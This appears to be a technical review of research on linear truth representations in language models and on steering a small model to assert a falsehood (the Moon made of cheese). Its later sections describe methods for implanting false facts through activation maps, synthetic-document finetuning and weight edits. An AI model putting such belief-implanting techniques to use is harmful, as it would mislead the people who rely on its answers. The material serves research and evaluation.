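To find the relevant hidden states, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13B model a prompt that labelled two statements as true or false and ended with an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then replaced individual hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Three groups of states affected the model's label for the last statement: those for the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, where the answer was already readable. They took the states at the end of the statement to represent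 whether it is true.

In the two larger models, these states formed separate groups for true and false statements. The researchers then tested whether the difference between the groups' means could change the model's answers. They computed this vector from statements about cities and added it to the states of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from the states of true ones. In the table, 0 means the model's labels didn't change, and 1 means it labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it did true ones, or the reverse.

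| Vector, Llama 2 13B | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Difference in means, cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Probe weights, cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A vector from one topic worked well on another, which is good evidence for a shift between false and true statements. The probe's weights did much worse, although the probe classified the statements about equally well. This is another case in which the best direction for detecting a property isn't the best one for inducing it.

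The last row is a reason for caution, because its vector came from text that is neither true nor false and captures only whether the final word is likely. Among the statements about Spanish words, truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, so this test can't separate them cleanly. Negated statements do separate them, because the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which is false. On datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely, probes for likelihood did worse than chance. The model must therefore represent something about truth beyond how plausible the text sounds.

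### What the word "not" does to the truth direction

In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for negated statements about cities was opposite to the direction for affirmative ones. The two directions were perpendicular some layers later, and aligned later still.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. One is a general truth direction, which separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not". Along the other, the order of true and false reverses when the statement is negated. If both directions matter equally, the four kinds of statement lie at the corners of a square:

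| Statement | General truth | Polarity-dependent truth |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 1 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 |

A probe fitted only to affirmative statements can use either coordinate or their sum, because the two coordinates always agree on those statements. A probe that uses the sum gives every negated statement a score of zero, and one that uses only the polarity-dependent coordinate misclassifies every negated statement.

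*Truth is Universal* reports the same two dimensions in Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Its classifier, which estimates the two directions separately, was 94% accurate on simple statements. It detected 95% of lies in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

The square also shows how a matrix could help. The difference in means between true and false statements is (2, 0). Adding it to a false affirmative statement moves the state from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), which is the position of a true negated statement. An affine map can instead add 2 to the first coordinate and reverse the sign of the second. It then takes each false group to the true group of the same polarity:

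(−1, −1) → (1, 1) and (−1, 1) → (1, −1).

This map is a reflection followed by a shift, so it fits the rotation claim but not the shift claim. But it works only on false statements. It would move a true affirmative statement from (1, 1) to (3, −1), which is outside the square.

### Recent tests of the truth direction

How much such a matrix could add depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and three other models. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement ranks above every true one.

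A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4. But from layers 4 to 10 it scored about 0 on negated statements, consistently ranking the false ones above the true ones. In the middle layers the problem disappeared. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each of the two directions:

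| Layer of Llama 3.1 8B | General truth | Polarity-dependent truth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers onwards | Larger share | Shrinking share |

Bürger and colleagues analyzed layer 12, where the two directions matter equally. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the square describes a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth. Deeper in the model, a single vector should be enough for both affirmative and negated statements, and the reflection would have little to correct.

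Harder statements also limit the shift. Some statements were about how many cities in a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model therefore represents whether the longer statements are true, but along a different direction. For arithmetic, the truth direction appeared later in the model than for simple facts, and it was weak when an equation had several steps. A map fitted to facts about capitals may therefore fail on claims that require counting or arithmetic.

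Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" in front of the same statements and fitted new probes. For simple facts, the new probes' weights were nearly perpendicular to the old ones. A probe's weights depend on the spread of the hidden states as well as on the difference between their means, so the means could differ in a similar direction under both prompts even if the weights did not. Probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the instruction was present, which is better evidence that the geometry changed. Probes fitted under differently worded instructions agreed closely with one another, so the main change seems to come from asking for an evaluation at all.

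### Why would a model encode truth linearly?

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that false statements tend to appear together, so a model that detects one can assign higher probability to others and predict the text better. This could explain why a language model represents truth even though much of the text it learns to predict is false.

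News articles give this some support. In a collection where annotators marked which events definitely did or did not happen, about 2.1% of events were marked as false. If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, so false claims do cluster, although they are rare in this kind of text.

The researchers then trained very small models on artificial sequences of four items: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. An example would be "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In each sequence, either both attributes were correct or both were random. In a version with one layer, they could follow how the truth direction arises:

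1. The model memorises the correct attribute for each subject. After "France", it adds a component for "Paris" to the hidden state.
2. When an attribute appears, the model subtracts a component for it. If the attribute is "Paris", the two components partly cancel. If it is "Rome", they don't, so the hidden state is longer.
3. The model rescales every hidden state to the same length. After a true statement there is less to scale down, so the prediction for the next attribute stays strong. After a false one, the prediction becomes weaker.

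True and false sequences became linearly separable only after the rescaling. Training also had two stages. In one typical setting, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches but did not separate true from false until about batch 7,500.

A large model is far more complicated, so this is only a possible explanation of what happens in one. But Llama 3 8B behaved as the theory predicts. The correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

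In the toy model, false attributes are random, so a false context makes every prediction less certain. Moving a state towards "false" would therefore weaken the prediction of "Paris" without selecting "London". To steer a model towards a particular falsehood, a map would need some other source of information about which one to predict.

### How far does context turn the truth vector?

The false sentences in that experiment concerned other facts, but a passage can also bear directly on the statement being tested. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) put a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a claim such as "The children are wet". Truth probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models generally responded to relevant premises, but they often also responded to ones that should make no difference, such as unrelated sentences or random characters.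 Moving the premise's hidden state along the truth direction also seemed to affect the claim's position along that direction, which suggests that the direction plays a part in the inference.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the effect of context as an angle. For each statement they wrote four prompts, telling the model to support or refute the statement, with or without a relevant passage. They recorded the last token's hidden state and used the correct answer to label one completion true and the other false. The truth vector for a statement is then

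v = h_true − h_false,

and the angle between the vectors with and without context is

θ = arccos( v_with · v_without / (‖v_with‖ ‖v_without‖) ).

They averaged θ over all statements in a dataset. If context shifted every hidden state by the same amount, the shift would cancel in each difference and θ would be zero. A rotation could produce any angle but would leave the length of v unchanged.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, and the eight sets of statements ranged from film plots to political claims. In all four models, the two vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers, and the angle between them became much smaller in the middle layers. The angle was smallest near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller models, but it never reached zero. In later layers it mostly stayed level, but in three of the models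 it rose again when the passage contradicted what the model was supposed to have learned.

Any added text might turn the vector somewhat, so Adarsh and colleagues repeated the measurement with five kinds of random or irrelevant text. The table shows how many more degrees the relevant passages turned the vector in the last layer than this text did. Each range covers the five comparisons.

| Model | Passage contradicts the model's knowledge | Passage agrees with it |
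|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 |

Contradiction therefore has a clear effect of its own in Llama and Mistral and a smaller, less consistent one in the other two models. The effect may be larger than the table shows, because these passages were designed to test larger models, and some of the statements may concern facts that these four never learned.

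The study is less informative about truth than its name for the vector implies. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors, so the angle between them is the same whichever completion is actually true. The angle measures how context changes the difference between being told to support a claim and being told to refute it, which may be related to truth but isn't the same thing.

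The failure to reach zero is also weak evidence against a shift, because the angle is computed from single statements. If each measurement included unrelated variation as long as the underlying vector, two measurements would typically be about 60 degrees apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, even if context didn't change the vector. Averaging the vectors over many statements before computing the angle would remove most of this variation.

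The results also don't establish a rotation. In the last layer, the average ratio of the squared lengths with and without context ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, not far from the 1 that a rotation requires. But even equal lengths wouldn't be enough, because some rotation connects any two vectors of equal length. The same rotation would have to work for many statements, including new ones, and the study doesn't test this.

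### Conversations that reverse one topic

A stronger challenge to a single map comes from the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues tested on Gemma 3 27B. Their probe gives a score φ to each question and answer, and they summarise a set of questions by the margin

Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)].

The margin is positive when the probe ranks the answers correctly overall and negative when it ranks them backwards. An "opposite day" prompt made the margin negative for a simple probe and for a probe for ethical and unethical answers, and a smaller test on Qwen3 14B gave similar results. These probes may have learned to detect which answer the model ought to give, which is usually the factual one. The researchers therefore trained a more robust probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts.

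A role-play conversation about the model's consciousness, the example given earlier, reversed this probe on that topic but not on general science. A second conversation, in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god, had the same effect on questions about chakras. The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as these accuracy figures show:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness talk | After chakras talk |
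|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The results on chakras are easier to interpret than those on machine consciousness, because people disagree about the factual answers to questions about machine consciousness. Opposite day reverses almost everything, so one reflection might describe its effect on the simple probe's direction, whereas the conversations reverse some facts and leave others unchanged.

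The effect appeared whether or not the model had written the conversation itself. Most of the experiments replayed scripts from elsewhere, and a live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakras conversation, one extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin partly back towards the facts. That exchange also unexpectedly weakened the margin for general facts.

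Stories that the prompt presented as fiction had much less effect than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a conscious language model with the same name as the one being tested changed it somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that the changes need not reflect any lasting change in what it knows. This explanation fits the argument between two copies especially well. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version showed little change.

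Steering became less predictable too. The researchers tested this with a different direction, fitted to the token just before the answer, which made the model more likely to say "yes" in an empty conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made the model more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, its effect was much the same as in the empty conversation. A fixed vector can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts, but this test doesn't show that steering along the factuality direction would reverse. The evidence also comes from only a few conversations.

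### A switch between the context and the model's memory

Changing only the instruction produces a much simpler pattern. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to rely on the passage or to ignore it. With the passage "Paris is in England", the right answer to "Where is Paris?" is "England" if the model is told to rely on the passage and "France" if it is told to ignore it. An example counted as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions.

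They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this task and looked for the layers where the instruction takes effect. Swapping the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 between the two versions of a prompt was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the passage became probable only after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

Next, they looked for a single direction at layer 16 that carries this choice. They trained a vector u of length one so that copying a state's component along u from one version of the prompt to the other would also switch the answer. Once they had u, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a fixed number c:

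h' = h − (h · u)u + cu.

With c = 6 the model should follow the passage, and with c = −6 it should use what it learned in training. The steered model was 83% accurate, compared with 95% for the fine-tuned model with written instructions. The same direction worked in the original instruction-following model, which scored 73% with no examples or fine-tuning, well above its score with written instructions. In the base model, which hasn't learned to answer questions in this format, the direction failed completely without examples but worked very well with ten. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

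The direction u was trained to change the output, so it could have exploited a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This is less likely because u also worked in models never trained on the task, and because ordinary prompts with different instructions had different values along it. Across versions of the model, the size of this difference had a correlation of 0.91 with task accuracy.

Because u is a row vector, u'u (its transpose times itself) is a square matrix, and h(u'u) = (h · u)u. The formula is therefore an affine map with W = I − u'u and b = cu. This fixed map takes states for one source of answers to states for the other, and it works for many kinds of facts. Its success doesn't show that a matrix is necessary, since adding a constant multiple of u might work as well. The map worked better when the passage stated the answer than when the model had to reason from the passage.

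### Could one fixed map carry factual states to counterfactual ones?

The map that Minder and colleagues found only has to change which source the model uses, because the passage in the prompt already contains a false answer. Later layers can then retrieve "England" or "London" as needed. This is why one direction can work for facts about cities, products and people.

Mapping states without a context to states with one is harder. For example, a factual answer about chakras has a particular hidden state in an empty conversation. The model may still represent that answer as factual after the consciousness conversation, but it represents it as non-factual after the chakras conversation. A fixed map gives only one output for each state, so it can't be right in both cases. A single map can therefore work for all counterfactual contexts only if its input includes some information about the context.

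That leaves the possibility of a separate map for each conversation. Even this may be more than an affine map can manage. Suppose one coordinate records whether an answer is factual (1) or not (−1), and another records whether the question is about the conversation's topic (1) or something else (0). The map has to reverse the truth coordinate only for questions about the topic:

| Answer | State before the conversation | Truth coordinate needed afterwards |
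|---|---|---|
| Factual, general | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Non-factual, general | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Factual, on the topic | (1, 1) | −1 |
| Non-factual, on the topic | (−1, 1) | 1 |

No affine map fits these four cases, because the new truth coordinate depends on the product of truth and topic, and an affine map can't multiply coordinates together. The least-squares solution sets the truth coordinate to zero in all four, which erases the difference between factual and non-factual answers.

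The map becomes possible if the model already has a coordinate for that product. This coordinate, s, equals the truth coordinate for questions about the topic and zero for all others. Subtracting 2s from the truth coordinate then gives all four answers correctly. Models sometimes have coordinates of this kind. For example, the polarity-dependent direction that Bürger and colleagues described is a product of truth and negation. It is unknown whether a model has a similar coordinate for truth about chakras, but researchers could measure this.

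None of the studies described here fits a regression from factual to counterfactual states and tests it on new topics. A good test would pair the states for each question and answer before and after a conversation, then compare the fitted map with a constant vector on held-out pairs. The held-out pairs should include general facts, which the map should leave unchanged, and questions about the topic that weren't used in fitting. Testing the same map on a different conversation would show whether it captures something general about counterfactual contexts or only the effect of the conversation used to fit it.

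## Can a fitted map make a model assert a false fact?

Herasymenko fitted maps for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and in one demonstration the steered model argued at some length that the Moon is made of cheese. But the evidence consists of sample outputs, and the ridge formula suggests that most of the effect came from the constant b rather than the matrix.

### From paired prompts to steered coordinates

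Herasymenko pairs prompts that contain the desired concept with prompts that lack it, and uses centred ridge regression at each layer to map the hidden states of the prompts without the concept onto those of the prompts with it. A further step selects which coordinates to steer, usually 20 to 300 per layer.

Each pair for switching the output to French consisted of a French sentence and the same sentence in another language. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers with 1,152 coordinates each. The French map steered 2,568 of these coordinates (about 9%), while the map for the false fact steered 6,636 (about 22%).

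The selection helps explain how the model could write fluently despite a penalty that should flatten its hidden states. In a typical layer, at least 850 of the 1,152 coordinates pass through unchanged. Some layers have no steered coordinates at all. Herasymenko attributes this to earlier layers having already made the whole change, which is what should happen when layers are fitted in order.

Surprisingly, one false fact needed more than twice as many coordinates as a whole language. Herasymenko found the language data much easier to work with, because a sentence and its translation produce clearly different hidden states. Two claims about the Moon differ in only a few words, so the difference between their states is small and noisy. This noise might also explain the larger count, if some coordinates passed the selection by chance.

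One of the Moon pairs reads "The truth is that the Moon made of cheese" and "The fact is that the Moon made of metal". Both statements are false, so the contrast, at least in this pair, is between cheese and metal. A map fitted to such pairs would learn to add the concept of cheese, which is a more modest result than mapping a model's factual geometry onto a counterfactual one.

The missing "is" was an accident, since Herasymenko is not a native speaker of English. Correcting the grammar made the steering slightly worse, so Herasymenko kept the errors, along with the difference between "truth" and "fact", which seemed to help a little. Herasymenko guesses that broken sentences act as noise and keep the regression from fitting sentence structure. Random noise in the inputs can have an effect like ridge regression's, but here both sentences lack the same word, so the error should mostly cancel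 within the pair. Without scores, it is also hard to know whether correcting the grammar really made the steering worse.

### What does a strong penalty leave?

With a small λ, the steered model contradicted itself, as in "The moon is made of rock... I mean cheese." The contradictions stopped when λ was above 1,500. When asked whether the Moon is made of cheese, the model answered with "a resounding *yes*" and said ancient Greek astronomers had theorized that it was a vast, layered cheese. The text is grammatical but repetitive, using the word "layered" four times within a few lines.

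Herasymenko calls this the "distillation regime" and suggests that once the penalty has removed everything but the main semantic component, the model stops rejecting the falsehood and starts generating justifications for it.

As shown earlier, though, ridge regression filters by how much the source states vary, not by meaning. With λ = 1,500, the factor d²/(d² + λ), where d² is the sum of squares along a direction, gives:

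| Sum of squares along the direction | Share of the slope that remains |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 1,500 | 50% |
| 100 | 6% |

A penalty of 1,500 shrinks the slope much more in some directions than in others. If there were 50 pairs, a direction with a standard deviation of 14 would keep 87% of its slope, and one with a standard deviation of 1.4 would keep 6%. Herasymenko does not report how widely Gemma's states vary, so it is hard to tell how strong the penalty is.

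The explanation has a more basic problem, which is that the source sentences never mention cheese. They differ in their wording and in what else they say about the Moon, and the penalty keeps the largest of these differences. Cheese appears in every target sentence, so it contributes mainly to the difference between the two means, and the method subtracts the means before it fits the matrix. For any λ, the average push on the source states is exactly ȳ − x̄. Raising λ changes only how the push varies around that average.

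This suggests another explanation for the result. If the data contain fewer pairs than coordinates, as a handwritten dataset probably does, a weakly penalised matrix fits chance features of the training sentences and shifts new states erratically. That could make a model's output waver between rock and cheese. A strong penalty removes much of this erratic behaviour and leaves something closer to one fixed shift. If so, the matrix was making the steering worse, and an ordinary steering vector should work about as well as the "distilled" map. Nobody has tested this prediction.

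The steered state also depends on whether the penalty acts on W, as Herasymenko's description suggests, or on W − I. To compare the two, suppose that the source and target states vary together along some direction with a least-squares slope of 1, which is plausible when paired sentences share most of their words. The middle columns show how much of the source state's variation remains at λ = 1,500.

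| Penalty on | Sum of squares 10,000 | Sum of squares 100 | Limit for very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 87% | 6% | Steered coordinates fixed at the target mean |
| W − I | 100% | 100% | Steered coordinates shifted by the difference in means |

With the usual penalty, the map at λ = 1,500 resembles a shift along directions where the states vary widely and a constant along the rest. With the other penalty, it would already be a plain shift in this example. Either limit, a constant or a shift, requires only one fixed vector per layer, so there is less reason to call the method matrix steering as λ rises.

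The rationalising may not need a special explanation either, because a language model that has just written "yes" will usually continue with reasons for "yes". *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of implanted facts, found that a reasoning model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, whether true or false. The map may therefore only need to change the first few words. One could test this by starting the unsteered model's answer with "a resounding yes" and letting it continue.

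### How narrow is the edit?

A reader of the post asked how precise the change was. They wanted to know whether the model would still say that the inner planets are made of rock, and what it would say about the moons of Jupiter. They also asked whether it could discuss chalky cheeses or the caves where cheese is made, and whether it would say there were cows on the Moon. Finally, they asked about perplexity and basic functional tests.

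Herasymenko answered mostly with predictions. The map probably wouldn't change what the model says about Jupiter's moons unless the prompt led back to our own Moon. Asked about mining on the Moon, the model might describe mining cheese, but if asked about cows, it would return to what it learned in training, that there are no cows in space. Herasymenko also said that perplexity "seems low" under the strong penalty because the model writes fluently and confidently. But a model can write confidently and still be damaged elsewhere, so it would be more useful to measure the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text about other subjects.

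The edit may not be narrow, because h' = hW + b applies the same W and b whatever a sentence is about. If the penalty is strong enough to leave only a constant shift, a sentence about Jupiter gets the same shift as one about the Moon. The shift might have no effect in later layers when the subject is Jupiter, but that has to be measured.

Herasymenko was clearer about the opposite problem, that the edit doesn't spread far enough. The map covers only associations close to the training pairs, so each further association needs more pairs. A pair can cover only one or two associations, because more complex prompts made the steering worse. Rewriting everything connected with the Moon would therefore take a huge dataset. By this account, the method changes how the model answers one kind of question and leaves most of its associations with the Moon unchanged.

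### Better-measured ways to implant a false fact

Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model holds an implanted fact. They asked whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the fact survives scrutiny and challenge, and whether the model's hidden states represent it like a true statement. They compared three methods on 24 false facts, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
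- **AlphaEdit.** This method edits the model's weights to replace one association with another, such as changing the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350 to 450 °F.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** The researchers trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The facts ranged from plausible news to what the study calls egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

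| Method | Used in related tasks | Survives challenge | Looks true to a standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Yes, except some egregious facts | Mostly |

In the gravity example, the finetuned model relied on an egregiously false fact in some settings but not others. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the false law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The Moon demonstration uses a direct, friendly question, the kind of test that reveals least about whether a model would rely on the implanted fact in other settings.

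Prompting shows this most clearly. Prompted models used the false fact in many tasks, and standard truth probes classified it as true, yet the models often abandoned it when a second model argued against it over four turns. Models told to pretend that a fact was true behaved similarly, scoring high on direct questions but low when also told to scrutinise their reasoning. The steered Gemma could be pretending too, and its published answer would look the same either way.

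Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit to implant false stories by breaking each one into single-sentence claims and editing them one by one, much as Herasymenko proposes to add pairs association by association. This often implanted one aspect of the fact without producing a coherent belief, and using more rewrites of each claim brought no consistent gain. AlphaEdit changes weights rather than hidden states, so the comparison is loose, but the result is some evidence against expecting more pairs to widen the Moon edit into a coherent belief.

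With the number of documents held at 40,000, training on more kinds of document greatly improved performance on indirect questions, which ask about a fact's consequences, but made little difference on direct ones. Even training on paraphrases of a single description produced good results on direct questions, so testing only those can make a narrow dataset look successful.

The linear form of the map may not be the main limitation. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues allowed only a rank-one change to each weight matrix they trained. Such a change adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the matrix's output, and the multiple depends linearly on the input. Training implanted the facts weakly after one pass through the documents but strongly after ten. Very simple linear changes can apparently implant a fact if the training signal is rich enough. Closed-form regression on short paired sentences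 uses a much poorer signal, but it is much cheaper. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a smaller OpenAI model, before any training.

A newer method aims to train a single model to believe any new fact placed in a special tag in the prompt, without retraining for each one. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unseen facts, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

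The trained model also worked out consequences of new facts that nobody had written training examples for, an ability the Moon map lacks. Its beliefs held up less well under push-back than those from finetuning on each fact separately, and egregiously false facts remained hard to implant. Sutradhar and Roger also report that small models often behaved as if they believed ordinary system prompts in safety-test scenarios. A model as small as Gemma 3 1B might therefore defend the claim that the Moon is made of cheese if told to, so a prompt is the first baseline to try.

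### Testing the matrix against a vector

Herasymenko says that matrix steering works better for translation than a fixed vector, but gives no scores to support this. The Moon experiment also has no baseline, no held-out questions and no second model. Missing baselines were a wider problem in this field. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH* because there was no direct way to compare steering methods with one another or with prompting and finetuning. They found that simple baselines beat one popular method.

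A fair test would keep the pairs, layers and coordinates the same and change one thing at a time. Each row of the table replaces the fitted map with something simpler.

| Replacement for the fitted map | What it would mean if this worked equally well |
|---|---|
| Difference in means on the same coordinates | A steering vector is enough |
| The same coordinates fixed at the target mean | The map works by overwriting part of the state |
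| A map fitted to shuffled pairs | The pairing contributes nothing |
| A system prompt that states the false fact | Steering does no more than an instruction |
| An opening "yes" written for the unsteered model | The rationalising does not come from steering |

The first row matters most. The vector must act on the same tokens as the map and get an equally thorough search for the best strength, a condition that the comparison between INCLINE and a steering vector did not meet. The researchers should also choose λ and the strength on separate questions, because if they raise λ until the answer about cheese reads well, that answer no longer counts as evidence.

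Some of the questions should avoid the word "cheese", since a model that has merely become more inclined to agree would also say yes to "Is the Moon made of cheese?" "What is the Moon made of?" is better, and asking the model to estimate the weight of a cubic metre of lunar ground would probe further. Moon rock weighs about three tonnes per cubic metre and hard cheese about one, so a model that had absorbed the false fact should give a low figure. To test whether the model's answers survive push-back, Sutradhar and Roger's script could be reused unchanged. It first asks the model whether it is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite, and counts only the answers that the model maintains through both rounds.

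Evidence from inside the model would be harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues use truth probes, and Sutradhar and Roger count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appear when they decode the middle layers. Either measure could test whether the steered model stops resisting the falsehood. But the map changes the internal states that both methods measure, so a different result might reflect only that change. Changes of the same size in random directions would serve as a control. The truth probe would also need to be checked in the same conversation, because context can reverse its output.

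The matrix is most likely to improve on a constant vector when the reader asks about Jupiter. Unlike the vector, it could learn to shift states about the Moon and leave others unchanged, provided that the model represents the subject linearly and the training data show the difference. One way to show the difference is to add sentences about Jupiter, Mars and ordinary cheese as pairs in which the source and the target are the same. The matrix's extra parameters would be justified if the refitted map changed the answers about the Moon as much as the vector did and did less damage to the answers about everything else.
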